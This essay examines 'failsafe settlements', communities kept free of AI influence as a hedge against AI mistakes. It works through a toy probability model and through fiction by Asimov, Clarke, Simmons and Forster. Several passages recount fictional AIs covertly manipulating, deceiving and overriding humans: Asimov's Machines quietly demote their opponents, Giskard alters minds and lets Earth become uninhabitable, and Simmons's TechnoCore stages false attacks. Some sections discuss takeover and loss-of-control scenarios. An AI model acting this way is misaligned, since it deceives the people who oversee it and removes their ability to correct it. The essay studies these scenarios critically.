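# Failsafe settlements: keeping part of humanity free of AI influence as insurance against an AI's mistakes

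## What a failsafe settlement is meant to do

A failsafe settlement is a community that people build and run without a powerful AI, so that if the AI makes a serious mistake, one line of human development remains that the mistake did not shape. The idea has no literature of its own, but science fiction writers, researchers who study catastrophes, people who want to settle Mars and AI safety researchers have all come up with versions of it, often while working on something else. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes a "precautionary world" that radically slows down dangerous technologies, and notes that people have given little serious thought to the institutions it would need. Slowing down in just one place seems to have received similarly little thought.

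A failsafe settlement might be a town of eight thousand people in a farming valley. Its foundry and machine shop make the town's ploughs, pumps and bicycles. The teachers use books that predate AI, and the council debates matters such as a dam without consulting a chatbot. The doctors read scans less well than the software in the nearest city does, and their patients accept that.

Insulating a failsafe settlement means keeping out goods, advice, ideas and infrastructure influenced by AI, as well as machines. Robots are easy to keep out, but a pump from outside may follow an AI's design, and a visiting cousin may bring opinions she formed in conversation with an AI.

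A failsafe settlement is like fire insurance, which a family buys hoping never to need it. The residents accept worse medicine and harder work now to limit their loss if the main plan fails. They will gain very little if the AI turns out well, and what they gain if it turns out badly depends on how it goes wrong.

### Three kinds of failure

A destructive failure kills people or destroys what they live on. It can happen through a hostile takeover or by accident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where an AI intentionally undermines the people in charge of it, from accidental loss of control. In one accidental case it describes, many AI systems compete for resources so fast that they drain the energy supply or the financial system before anyone can step in. A town that gets its power from its own water wheel might be mostly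 unaffected by the resulting blackout.

A steering failure leaves people alive but shifts their values, choices or institutions in a direction they would not have taken without AI. Suppose that nearly everyone consults the same few assistants about whom to marry, what to study and how to vote, and that the assistants lean very slightly towards caution. Forty years later, people start fewer businesses and families, yet they are content and nobody has lied to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how people form beliefs and preferences among the things AI can affect, and ties autonomy to having values that are genuinely one's own. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, because it could happen while people stay alive and prosperous.

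Calling this a failure requires comparing it with a counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without the AI. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a forum post, describes this baseline as "how human life would unfold without AI influence". (AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and "fooming" is slang for runaway self-improvement.) Nobody can observe the baseline once the AI is everywhere. The comparison also measures only the AI's influence, which may be good or bad, since people without AI might have spent those forty years at war.

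A dependence failure is the breakdown or withdrawal of AI systems that a society has come to rely on. There is already some small-scale evidence of such reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors who had used AI-assisted diagnosis for several months were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. The study covers one skill over a few months, so it provides little evidence about a whole economy over decades. But a dependence failure does not require an AI that seeks power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected society to depend so critically on millions of interacting AI agents that people could not simply turn them off to find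 the fault.

The usual safeguard against losing an AI system is a manual fallback. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which concerns how firms cope with losing an AI component, calls such a fallback "fictional" if the firm has shut down the manual process or let the skill lapse. Regulators mostly don't check whether the fallback would work. *The Law of Stop* (2026) covers existing rules on emergency operations, incident response and recovery, none of which requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

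### Four jobs

The simplest job for a settlement is to survive. *Resilience via fragmented power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the biological version of the argument, which is that a species survives a local disaster because other members live elsewhere. The settlement needs enough people and food and must be far enough away, but its residents don't need to know anything about AI.

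A failsafe settlement could also serve as a comparison. The Amish already do something like this in reverse, watching what a new technology does to their neighbours before deciding whether to adopt it. "The Amish use us as an experiment", the researcher Jameson Wetmore says in a passage that UnHerd reprints. With a failsafe settlement, the AI-using majority would watch the town, which would give them the baseline they lack. It would be a poor baseline, because the settlers chose to go and so differ from everyone else from the first day, and because a valley of eight thousand people differs from a city of ten million in many ways besides AI. If birth rates halved in the cities and held steady in the valley, that would be only a clue that AI was the cause. Ten towns with different kinds of founders would give a much better clue.

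A settlement could also restore lost skills. After a dependence failure, its people could send out doctors who can diagnose unaided and engineers who can run a power station by hand. As a rough illustration, if twenty doctors each trained ten others every five years, and all their pupils did the same, there would be nearly 300,000 doctors after twenty years. That would rebuild the profession, but too slowly to help people who need a hospital next week.

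The last job is to judge the AI's work from outside. Tegan Maharaj, an AI safety researcher with a background in ecology, proposes something close to this in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* (2025). The paper calls for "AI free safe zones, both physical and online" and for more variety among the people who hold decision-making power, since a uniform group is prone to groupthink and can miss something big. People who had never taken the AI's advice would at least bring different assumptions when judging whether things were going well.

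These purposes conflict. The town is more likely to survive if nobody visits it, but outsiders have to observe it to use it as a comparison. To judge the AI's work, the townspeople have to learn about the world outside, probably from reports that the AI helped to write. Restarting skills requires roads and a common language when the need arises. Any channel that lets the town influence the world also exposes the town to outside influence.

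### Common-cause failure

Engineers have long experience of backups that fail along with the thing they back up. If a hospital has two emergency generators that each fail to start one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in ten thousand. But if one in ten of each generator's failures comes from something that stops both machines, such as dirty fuel in a shared tank, both will fail about one time in a thousand. That is roughly ten times as often as planners would expect if they assumed the failures were independent.

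This is a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* defines it as the failure of several redundant components, within the period that matters, from a shared cause. The causes are often ordinary. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance, and one of the commission's examples is an emergency diesel generator that failed because of paint.

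The NRC's experience with plant operators is directly relevant to failsafe settlements. After one machine fails, operators often try to show that its twin was never at risk, by testing the twin successfully or by pointing to small differences in its parts. The NRC does not accept a passed test as proof. The real cause often lies in the organisation that looked after both machines, so comparing their parts won't reveal it.

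The founders of a settlement could keep computer chips out of its machine shop and still take their crop plan, school curriculum or whole idea of a good town from the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. A settlement meant as a backup in case the AI steers humanity wrong has to get its ideas from a different source, and that is much harder to check than whether a machine shop contains chips.

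### A rough model of what the hedge is worth

The following model is illustrative. Nobody has measured any of its numbers.

benefit = p × s × i × u × v

- p is the chance that the AI makes a serious mistake.
- s is the chance that the settlement survives the mistake.
- i is the chance that the settlement does not share the mistake.
- u is the chance that the settlers can act on their independence, for instance by sending out teachers, or by persuading anyone to listen.
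- v is the value that they then save.

The probability s assumes that the mistake has happened, i also assumes that the town has survived, and u also assumes that it has survived without sharing the mistake. Multiplying the probabilities therefore gives the chance that all the events happen. *Defence in depth against human extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) similarly divides protection into preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and staying resilient if it does, and concludes that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three. A settlement belongs mainly to the resilience layer.

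If p = 0.1, s = 0.5, i = 0.3 and u = 0.4, the benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.006, or 0.6% of v. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also gives a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and 5% with pragmatic precautions, but this is one person's judgement rather than a finding of the survey.

Suppose the AI is hostile and aims to destroy the settlement, so s falls to 0.01. With everything else unchanged, the benefit is 0.012% of v, a fiftieth of the earlier figure. The table also gives guesses for a steering failure and a dependence failure. Almost any town would survive a steering failure, but few would escape it. A town with working hand skills would both survive and escape a dependence failure.

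| Case (p = 0.1 throughout) | s | i | u | Benefit, as a share of v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| Hostile AI | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.012% |
| Steering failure | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.19% |
| Dependence failure | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.9% |

The hedge looks best against dependence and worst against a hostile AI, but v varies by row. The town would save the rest of the world some years of recovery after a dependence failure, whereas its residents might be the only people left after a hostile takeover. On these numbers, the hedge is worth the same in both cases if v is 240 times larger in the hostile one. People who give great weight to future generations will think v is larger than that, while others will see 0.012% as close to nothing.

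Estimating the factors separately and then multiplying them can overstate the value of the hedge. Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying risk factors as a universal rule, because the relevance of each factor changes with the pathway and the outcome. Suppose planners will end up with one of two towns, each equally likely. The first trades freely with the AI economy, so it has s = 0.9 but i = 0.1. The second is isolated and poor, with s = 0.4 and i = 0.6. The averages are 0.65 and 0.35, which multiply to about 0.23. The true chance of surviving without sharing the mistake is the average of 0.09 and 0.24, or about 0.17. Multiplying the averages gives too high a figure because the town that is more likely to survive is less likely to stay independent.

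The benefit of a failsafe settlement has to exceed its cost, and also exceed what the same money could achieve elsewhere. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) applies this test to refuges off the planet, requiring a programme to show a benefit against a specific threat after allowing for readiness, conditional survival, common dependencies, lifetime cost and feasible alternatives. It also points out that a few years' warning is no use for a project that takes decades unless the independent capacity already exists, which is equally true of a settlement on Earth.

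Forecasters can debate p, and v is largely an ethical question. The other three factors, s, i and u, concern what happens to small communities beside much stronger ones, so we can test guesses about them against the historical, fictional and legal cases.

### The main argument on each side

The argument for a settlement starts from mistakes that everyone shares. If every institution has taken the same advice, a mistake is hard to notice because there is no other approach to compare the results with. Even if someone notices it, there may be nobody left who knows another way of doing things. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of human influence as permanent only once people have no realistic means of restoring it, and a living community with its own skills and habits could be one such means.

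Maharaj connects this to the off switch, which she doubts people would ever use without a working human backup, because the economic cost would be too high. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that officials are more likely to order an emergency shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. But this argument calls for far more than one town, because a single valley makes a shutdown bearable for only eight thousand people. Maharaj wants backups at every level, from the individual to the country.

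The argument against failsafe settlements is that an AI powerful enough to make them necessary is also powerful enough to defeat them. Gruetzemacher sets aside scenarios in which regaining control is impossible. No response plan helps in these cases, so the only useful work is preventing them. Nielsen raises the possibility of technologies that are extremely hard to defend against in any environment, such as an easily made self-replicating machine. These could also harm people in an isolated settlement, who breathe the same air as everyone else.

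*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* reports and largely accepts a two-part objection to the idea. The first part is that a runaway self-improving AI will not preserve an AI-free option, even if its makers try to ensure that it does. The second is that an AI good enough to preserve the option would probably offer people something better.

A defender can answer that this describes only some of the ways to fail. A blackout, for example, isn't aimed at anyone. An assistant that slowly changes its users' habits has no particular reason to pursue people who never talk to it, although some of its influence will still reach them through its users. The strength of this answer depends on whether the serious mistakes come mostly from AIs that would act against a settlement or from AIs that would hardly notice it.

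## Isaac Asimov's robot-free settlers

A powerful AI might attack a settlement, hardly notice it, or decide that a settlement would be good for people and arrange for one to exist. The American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov moved towards the third possibility in stories from 1950 to 1986. In the earliest of these, machines that run the world economy quietly demote the people who oppose them. In the later ones, robots help people build worlds without robots.

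Asimov's robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics, which their makers build into their brains. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people unless an order would break the first law. It must protect itself unless doing so would break either of the first two.

### Machines that demote their opponents

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) takes place in 2052. Four Machines, one for each region of the world, work out what the factories, mines and farms should produce, and war, famine and unemployment are over. No human can check the Machines' circuits. Mathematicians designed a brain, used it to help design a better one, and after ten such steps could no longer follow the result.

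Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, has noticed small mistakes. A steel company has made 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a food plant in China is laying people off. The Machines cannot be faulty, according to the head of research, because they correct themselves. Nobody can have fed them false data, because they reject any figure that conflicts with everything else they know. The remaining explanation is disobedience, and Byerley finds that several of the managers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring instructions in order to discredit the Machines, and he wants to ban the Society.

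Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on robot psychology, tells him that the mistakes are deliberate. The managers can't harm the Machines by disobeying, because the Machines use each act of disobedience as data. Suppose a Machine wants 90,000 tons of steel from a mill whose manager always makes 20% more than it asks for. It asks for 75,000 tons, and the manager makes 90,000, thinking he has defied it. If there is too much steel anyway, Calvin reasons, the Machine must have wanted the manager to fail.

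The Machines do as little harm as they can. One member of the Society loses his iodine plant when a more efficient one opens in the same city, and he takes a lesser job there. An engineer quits the canal after a cave-in, insisting that he followed the Machine and that it later changed its answer. Calvin explains that the Machines work for everyone rather than for any one person, so for them the First Law now means that no Machine may harm humanity. Because losing the Machines would wreck the economy, they protect humanity by moving aside anyone who threatens them.

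Opting out stops working even though nobody forbids it. The managers may still ignore advice, hold meetings and complain, but those who do so lose the positions that gave them the power to change anything. An AI could treat a farming valley the same way. If the valley's pump works began to attract imitators, the AI could arrange for a cheaper one to open in the next town, and the valley's young people might go to work there, which the council would see as an ordinary business failure.

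This kind of prediction works much less well for one erratic person than for many. Suppose the manager of the steel mill flipped a coin every year and overproduced by 20% only on heads. To be right on average, the Machine would have to ask for about 82,000 tons, but output would still be about 8,000 tons too high or too low every year. If a hundred managers did this independently, most of the errors would cancel, and total output would usually be within 2% of the target.

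Calvin admits she is guessing. When Byerley's staff asked a Machine to explain the steel figures, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." She takes this to mean that people would be unhappy to learn the truth. Her theory and Byerley's fit much the same facts, since both predict that opponents of the Machines will do badly. Anyone who used a failsafe settlement as a comparison would have the same difficulty. If towns without AI kept failing, outsiders might conclude that people can't manage without AI, even if an AI had undermined the towns.

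The food supply in the story would also be at risk if the Machines failed. The food plant in China is one of dozens that feed 1.7 billion people, largely on yeast. Breeding for flavour has left some of the yeasts unable to live on salts and sugar, and only a Machine can plan the supply of everything they need. The four Machines can't be relied on as backups for one another. Calvin points out that each uses the others' results as data, so an error in one would spread to all four.

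Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had a say, because climate, economic forces and war always decided what happened. Her standard is too high, because people never had full control, but no machine had chosen their future for them. The Machines also single out people who oppose them, which the weather does not do.

Calvin also suggests that a farming society with fewer people might be best, in which case the Machines would lead humanity there without telling anyone. A valley with its own foundry and no computers could then be what the Machines had planned, so its residents' simple life would not be evidence that they were independent.

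The Machines act only against people who threaten them, so they might leave a quiet valley alone. In the rough model of the hedge's value, s (the chance that the settlement survives) would then be high, but u (the chance that the settlers can act on their independence) would be close to zero, because the valley would be safe only as long as the settlers could not change anything.

### Who should build the new worlds?

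In Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn*, published thirty-three years later, people have settled fifty planets besides Earth. Their inhabitants, the Spacers, live for three or four centuries and leave most of the work to robots. People on Earth live shorter lives in enclosed Cities. Aurora, the strongest Spacer world, has to decide how to settle the rest of the galaxy.

One party, the Globalists, wants to send humanlike robots ahead. According to Fandomania, the robots would make each planet so comfortable that Aurorans would find everything just as it was at home. The other party, the Humanists, wants space to be open to everyone, especially people from Earth, whose short lives give them less to lose and who have a stronger sense of community.

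The Globalist plan is safer for the first generation. Without robots, some settlers will die from bad water, failed harvests and accidents that robots could have prevented. Giskard, a robot who favours settlers from Earth, accepts these deaths because he thinks the settlers will gain more by managing alone. In his view, Aurorans live behind walls made of robots, which shield them from every misfortune. At least some people in Earth's Cities notice the solid walls around them and want to get out, but Aurorans don't try to escape because they don't know their walls are there. Giskard also thinks that long life makes Aurorans too individualistic to pool their scientific work.

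Another reason to prefer the Humanist plan is that it reduces the risk of common-cause failure. If robots build each new planet to resemble Aurora, and Auroran society has a flaw that takes three hundred years to appear, every copy will have it too, and fifty copies will be little safer than one. Settlers who build for themselves may build badly, but their mistakes won't be copied from Aurora. The same choice arises on the Moon and Mars, where robots may well do the first building.

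The novel opens with Elijah Baley, a detective from Earth, supervising a group of would-be settlers who practise outside the City once a week. They hoe clumsily. Robots could do the work much better, but the humans have ordered them to stand aside. When Baley began, he couldn't walk that far from the City without turning back. He gained this ability by going without help, whereas the doctors became worse at detecting tumours after months of using AI.

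Yet Baley's group can't leave on its own. Earth's government won't let them go without Aurora's approval and won't give them ships, so Baley hopes to get both from the Spacers. A real settlement might likewise be most dependent at its founding, when it needs land, permission and transport from the society it is leaving.

The sequel, Asimov's *Robots and Empire* (1985), shows the Spacers two centuries later. The people of Solaria, one of the fifty Spacer worlds, have abandoned it, and Gladia, who was born there, wonders whether the other worlds will follow. Fandom's *Robots and Empire*, an article in a fan encyclopedia, describes how Kelden Amadiro, the Globalist leader, failed to push the Spacers into expanding because they were reluctant to give up their comforts. Giskard had predicted much the same. But the Spacers have both robots and very long lives, so we can't tell which caused their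 decline. If it was long life, keeping robots off a new world would achieve little.

### Robots that want a world without robots

On Aurora, Baley investigates the destruction of a humanlike robot's mind. He discovers that Giskard did it, and that Giskard can read and alter minds. By destroying the robot, Giskard stopped Amadiro from learning how to build more humanlike robots and created a reason to bring Baley to Aurora. He nudged Gladia to suggest Baley, the Humanist leader to pass on her suggestion, and the head of the government to agree. Then he put obstacles in Baley's way to see how someone from Earth would cope.

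Stoskopf (2019), in *The Robots of Dawn and Robots and Empire by Isaac Asimov*, describes this as a secret mission to evaluate whether to help Earth's people settle space. Giskard, himself a robot, decides to help them. He also decides, without asking the people concerned, that no robots should go along, because robots would start to build the same walls that are paralysing Aurora. He lets Baley remember their conversation but makes sure that Baley will never want to tell anyone.

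By the time of Asimov's *Robots and Empire*, people from Earth have founded many new worlds. These Settlers shun robots, but they aren't completely cut off from them. Settler ships land on Solaria to salvage the robots left behind, and the Settler captain D. G. Baley is named after Daneel and Giskard, two robots who knew his ancestor. When Gladia visits Baleyworld, a Settler planet, she brings both robots with her. She asks a packed hall whether this was wrong, and the audience roars "No!" and applauds. The Settlers know that Daneel and Giskard are robots, but they don't know that Giskard can alter people's minds.

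The Settlers' success also makes them a target. *Robots and Empire*, Switzer's review of the novel, quotes a prediction that the Spacers will see the Settlers as a growing danger and decide to stop them by drastic means. A successful failsafe settlement might similarly be in more danger from the people who rely on the AI than from the AI itself.

Amadiro and his assistant, Levular Mandamus, plan to make Earth's crust radioactive. While trying to stop them, Daneel and Giskard work out a "Zeroth Law" that ranks above the other three: a robot may not harm humanity, or let it come to harm by doing nothing. Calvin had attributed the same principle to the Machines. The Zeroth Law allows Giskard to alter Amadiro's mind, since Amadiro wants the radiation to rise quickly. Mandamus wants it to rise slowly, over 150 years according to TV Tropes' *Robots and Empire*, which would give people time to leave.

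As Stoskopf recounts, Mandamus argues that the disaster will force Earth's people to colonise other worlds and end a reverence for Earth that holds the Settlers back. Giskard also thinks that humanity should leave Earth, so he lets the plan go ahead and erases Mandamus's memory of it. Similar reasoning made one man lose his iodine plant in Asimov's 1950 story, but here it makes everyone lose Earth. The strain of harming people without being certain that humanity will benefit destroys Giskard's brain, and he passes his powers to Daneel before he dies.

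### Is a settlement independent if an AI set it free?

The Settlers have no robots to do their work, so their daily lives are largely independent and they avoid whatever harm the Spacers suffer by relying on robots. But they can't protect humanity from a mistake in Giskard's plan. If he is wrong that people should spread across the galaxy, the Settlers are carrying out his mistake, and he has removed the most obvious alternative by letting Earth become uninhabitable.

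Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 20% chance of being wrong about where humanity should go and an independent 20% chance of being wrong about how people should live day to day. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. A settlement that the AI founds without machines escapes only if the AI is right about the direction and wrong about daily life, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. So i, the chance that the settlement does not share the mistake if the AI makes one, is 16/36, or about 0.44. A settlement that people founded against the AI's wishes could escape both mistakes, but it would probably be less likely to survive.

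The robots also keep the power to interfere. Giskard tells Baley that robots may step in again one day, and Daneel inherits the means to do it. The robots' goodwill therefore doesn't make the Settlers secure. A better test of their independence is whether they could persist in something the robots considered a serious mistake. The Settlers have no assurance that they could, and neither would people living under an AI that enforces a ban on other AI.

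### Daneel's backup plan

*Foundation and Earth* (1986) takes place thousands of years later, in a galaxy full of people with very few robots. Golan Trevize, a politician, has endorsed a future called Galaxia, in which the whole galaxy would share one mind. He chose by intuition and doubts his choice, so he goes looking for Earth. Of the three Spacer planets he visits on the way, only Solaria still has people. They have survived by hiding underground, but they avoid even one another and kill anyone who lands, so they are no help to anyone else.

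Earth is too radioactive to live on, but Trevize finds Daneel on its Moon. Daneel has been guiding humanity since Baley's time. He brought about both psychohistory, a science that predicts how very large populations will behave, and Gaia, a planet with a single shared mind and the model for Galaxia. Psychohistory makes it possible to plan for people as they are, including their quarrels and wars, while Galaxia would change people themselves. If one approach turned out to be a mistake, the other might still succeed. Daneel also manoeuvred Trevize, a human being, into choosing, although he did not control which choice Trevize made.

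Having two plans protects against an AI's own errors better than having one. But both plans come from one robot, Daneel, who had decided that humanity's problem was internal conflict. If that diagnosis was wrong, both plans could fail together. Both also depend on Daneel's brain, which is deteriorating. He can no longer design a replacement, and he wants to merge with the mind of a Solarian child so that he can last long enough to oversee Galaxia.

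Leaving the decision to a human is less of a safeguard than it seems. Daneel would not need to tamper with Trevize's decision if he had picked someone whose judgement he could already predict, just as a company that hires a friendly auditor doesn't need to bribe him. Giskard had done something similar when he studied Baley's mind and planned to work with people like him, knowing that Baley was not typical of Earth. If an AI selects the founders of ten towns this way, the towns may disagree about many things and still share whatever trait the AI was looking for.

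Opposition to an AI can be useful even if the AI arranged it. Software companies pay people to break into their products, and these testers find real faults even though the company chose them. This works because the company tells the testers what they are testing, and they can report faults it would rather not hear about. Calvin's Machines, Giskard and Daneel all conceal what they are doing, so the people who might have corrected them don't know there is anything to correct. To create a genuine check on itself, an AI could disclose its part in founding a settlement, let the founders select themselves, and give up the means to intervene. The settlers would still have to verify that it had done so.

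### Why the stories are not evidence

People still use these stories to think about AI. Deseret News (2026), for instance, opened a magazine article with the plot of "The Evitable Conflict". The stories are good for finding gaps in an argument. They illustrate that a society without robots can still follow a robot's plan, a possibility that doesn't depend on the fiction. But they aren't evidence of how likely this is, because Asimov decided what would happen.

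Asimov had practical reasons for some of these decisions. His older Foundation stories, about the fall of a galactic empire, have no robots, and in the 1980s he wanted to combine them with his robot stories into a single history. EBSCO's *The Robots of Dawn by Isaac Asimov* describes that novel as the first step in explaining where the robots went. For the two series to fit together, the Spacers, whom robots served, had to give way to Settlers without robots, regardless of what would really happen to two such societies.

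The plots also depend on abilities and restraints that real systems lack. Calvin's Machines stop at demoting their opponents because the First Law keeps the harm to a minimum, and Giskard dies from the strain of breaking it. No developer knows how to build a law that reliable into an AI, so a real system that tried to remove its critics might go much further. But a real system might not target its critics at all, and it would make mistakes in predicting them. It also couldn't alter someone's mind directly, as Giskard does. It would have to influence people through advice, prices and products, and researchers can measure at least some of those effects.

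## Communities outside machine-run societies in Clarke and Simmons

Asimov's Settlers live without robots because a robot wanted them to. Arthur C. Clarke and Dan Simmons also wrote about people who live apart from a machine-run society, but in their books no machine arranged the separation. In Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), the outsiders live safely but share a false belief with the people of the city they avoid. In Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), AIs turn most of humanity against the outsiders.

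### Diaspar and Lys

Clarke's story is set billions of years from now, when the oceans have gone and most of Earth is desert. A Central Computer runs Diaspar, an enclosed city that nobody has left for as long as anyone can remember. The computer stores the citizens' minds and builds them new bodies. They live for about a thousand years, then go back into storage. Vanderbilt University's *Diaspar*, a page for a literature course, quotes Clarke's description of the machines as "the real administrators of Diaspar".

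The people of Lys live in villages behind mountains that hold back the desert, and they use machines only to save labour. They have children, grow old and die. They are also telepaths, and Gaydosik (2019) notes in *The City and the Stars by Arthur C. Clarke* that their science and philosophy are still vigorous.

The people of Diaspar stay at home out of fear. They believe that alien Invaders once drove humanity back from the stars and spared Earth on condition that people never left it again. The city's designers also changed human nature to suit an enclosed life, robbing it "of ambition and the fiercer passions", as their leader Yarlan Zey puts it. Lys protects itself by making visitors from Diaspar either stay for good or return with all memory of the trip erased. As a result, the people of Diaspar have forgotten that Lys exists.

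The two societies have lived apart for about a billion years, yet both believe in the Invaders, who never existed. In fact, the old galactic empire tried to create a mind without a body but produced a mad one that devastated the galaxy. The ancestors of both societies turned away from space in response. The myth of the Invaders, which grew up afterwards, works like a common-cause failure, and more time apart does not correct it. Founders who left a real AI-using society would also take its mistaken beliefs with them, which is a reason to found a settlement early, before an AI has had decades to influence what the founders think.

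Each society has kept things the other lost. Diaspar has immortality and a complete record of its own past, but no children, and its people experience love without tenderness. Lys has families and a living landscape, but its people have given up long life and fear space travel. Alvin, the young man from Diaspar who uncovers the truth, needs help from both societies. He finds a robot among ruins in Lys, and only Diaspar's computer can get past the block on what the robot knows. The robot leads him to a starship, and in space he meets Vanamonde, a second bodiless mind that remembers the empire. Only the telepaths of Lys can read Vanamonde's memories.

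Clarke presents both societies as stagnant and ends with them preparing to explore the galaxy again. Moylan's Marxist reading, *Ideological Contradiction in Clarke's The City and the Stars* (1977), objects that this is unfair to Lys. Moylan sees Lys as a perfectly realised utopia, where people do dignified work and develop several skills, and argues that Clarke pushes it aside because Lys has no use for an empire. Moylan has a point, since Lys looks stagnant mainly if progress means travelling to the stars. But its people have believed a false account of their history for a billion years, even though the ruins of the supposed battle are inside their borders. This suggests that they have stopped checking what they believe, which is a worse sign than staying on one planet.

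### Citizens designed to leave

Diaspar's designers also worried about stagnation and, according to Moylan, introduced two unusual kinds of citizen to guard against it. Jesters cause small crises to keep life interesting. Uniques, such as Alvin, are new people who lack the earlier lives, stored in the computer's memory, that tie other citizens to the city. They don't share the other citizens' fear of going outside.

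The Uniques are a hedge against the designers' own plan. The designers thought people would be safest in a sealed city, but they could be wrong, or the world outside could change. They couldn't predict when leaving would become a good idea, so they had the computer occasionally produce someone who would want to leave.

"Occasionally" here means fifteen times in a billion years. The fourteen Uniques before Alvin reached Lys and stayed there, so Diaspar learned nothing from them. Lys's rule about visitors protects an AI-free community, but it had disabled Diaspar's failsafe all fourteen times. Alvin knows that the telepaths will make him beg to turn back, and he gets home only because he orders his robot to carry him away and ignore him if he begs.

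A failsafe inside the system takes far fewer resources than a separate society. Diaspar needs only one unusual citizen, a Unique, at a time, while Lys needs farmland, a water supply and a mountain range. But the Uniques depend on the machine they are supposed to be a check on. The Central Computer creates them, and Alvin finds his way out by running its model of the city back to an age when trains still left. If the computer failed or lost its records, there would be no more Uniques and no way out for the last one, but Lys would carry on as before.

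A modern hospital could try something similar by training one doctor in twenty to work without diagnostic software. This would preserve some skill at a modest cost, and the hospital could compare the two groups' results. However, these doctors would still read their colleagues' notes, and a manager looking for savings could quickly end the scheme, which would be harder to do with a separate town.

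### Gates that AIs supply

In Simmons's 29th century, most people belong to the Hegemony, a union of planets that depends on farcasters, gates that let people step instantly from one world to another. The TechnoCore, a society of AIs that broke away from human control long ago, supplies the gates, and people don't understand the technology well enough to replace it. The Ousters are humans who have altered their bodies to suit deep space and live there without the gates.

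People in the Hegemony arrange their lives around the gates. The poet Martin Silenus once owned a house with rooms on 36 planets, joined by gates, including a bathroom on a raft in an ocean. The gates also change the planets they connect. In *Hyperion*, a diplomat known as the Consul describes how his grandmother's people, the islanders of Maui-Covenant, revolted when the Hegemony came to link their planet by gate. They expected the gate to bring crowds of outsiders who would destroy their way of life. The Hegemony crushed the revolt and absorbed the planet.

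The islanders worried about human visitors, but the gates also serve the AIs. In *The Fall of Hyperion*, the TechnoCore turns out to live inside the farcaster network and to use human brains for its own computing. Nobody noticed, because humans couldn't build the gates and so couldn't inspect them properly. By contrast, if an outside company built a bridge for a failsafe settlement, the town's own engineer could check every beam.

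Infrastructure can influence people even if it contains nothing hidden. If an AI runs the only railway into a farming valley and charges little to carry grain but a lot to carry fruit, the farmers will cut down their orchards within a few years. The AI will have given them no advice, and they may believe they made the decision entirely by themselves.

The Ousters avoid this kind of influence, but as a result most Hegemony citizens have never met one and think of them as barbarians. The two sides fight, and an Ouster fleet is heading for the planet Hyperion as the first novel opens. In the second novel, the TechnoCore sends other fleets that start to destroy Hegemony planets, and people blame the Ousters. The TechnoCore also offers the government a weapon to use against the Ousters, but it would in fact kill most of the Hegemony's own people.

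This deception works because it adds a false attack to a real one, and because hardly anyone can check. The Consul learns the truth by visiting the Ousters and talking to them. An AI that wanted to get rid of a failsafe settlement might likewise persuade the neighbours that the settlers were spreading disease or hiding weapons, then leave the job to them. A settlement's survival therefore depends partly on what outsiders believe about it.

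### What it costs to cut the gates

Meina Gladstone, the head of the Hegemony's government, eventually orders the destruction of every gate at once. This stops the TechnoCore from exterminating humanity, but civilisation collapses on many planets, and a mob kills Gladstone. Families are split between worlds that are now years apart by ship, and anyone in a room reached by a gate, like Silenus's bathroom on the raft, is stranded there. The Ousters, who never had gates, lose very little, but they can't help hungry cities on planets they can't reach in time.

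How badly each planet suffers depends on how much it still does for itself. Suppose a planet has stored enough food to feed everyone for 90 days. If it also grows 60% of what it eats, the store has to cover only the other 40% and will last 225 days, which gives farmers time to plant and harvest more. If it grows only 10%, the store will last 100 days.

Preparation would have saved many lives, but Gladstone could hardly prepare in public, because telling every planet to stock up and plant more would have revealed her plan to the TechnoCore. A government can announce the shutdown of a failing but harmless system a year ahead. If the system is a hostile AI, the government may have to choose between surprising it and preparing people for the shutdown, unless they have already kept up farms and manual skills for other reasons.

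The shutdown also fails to destroy the TechnoCore. In the sequels, *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997), set nearly three centuries later, it is secretly working with the Catholic Church, which now rules much of humanity and can bring its members back from the dead. People had given up instant travel to escape the AIs' influence, but their descendants accepted that influence again in exchange for resurrection.

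### Forster's Homeless

A society can lose the machines it relies on without any such decision. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined a world where people live alone in underground cells and a global Machine meets all their needs. Almost nobody can still survive on the surface. People who refuse to revere the Machine face the threat of "Homelessness", which means exile to the surface.

The story's final part, Forster's *The Machine Stops (Part III)*, opens with the abolition of respirators, the breathing equipment that people need to visit the surface. Nobody has to force this on them, because "advanced thinkers" such as Vashti, one of the two main characters, already consider the visits foolish and slightly improper. People who find a fallback embarrassing can give it up without resistance, years before they need it.

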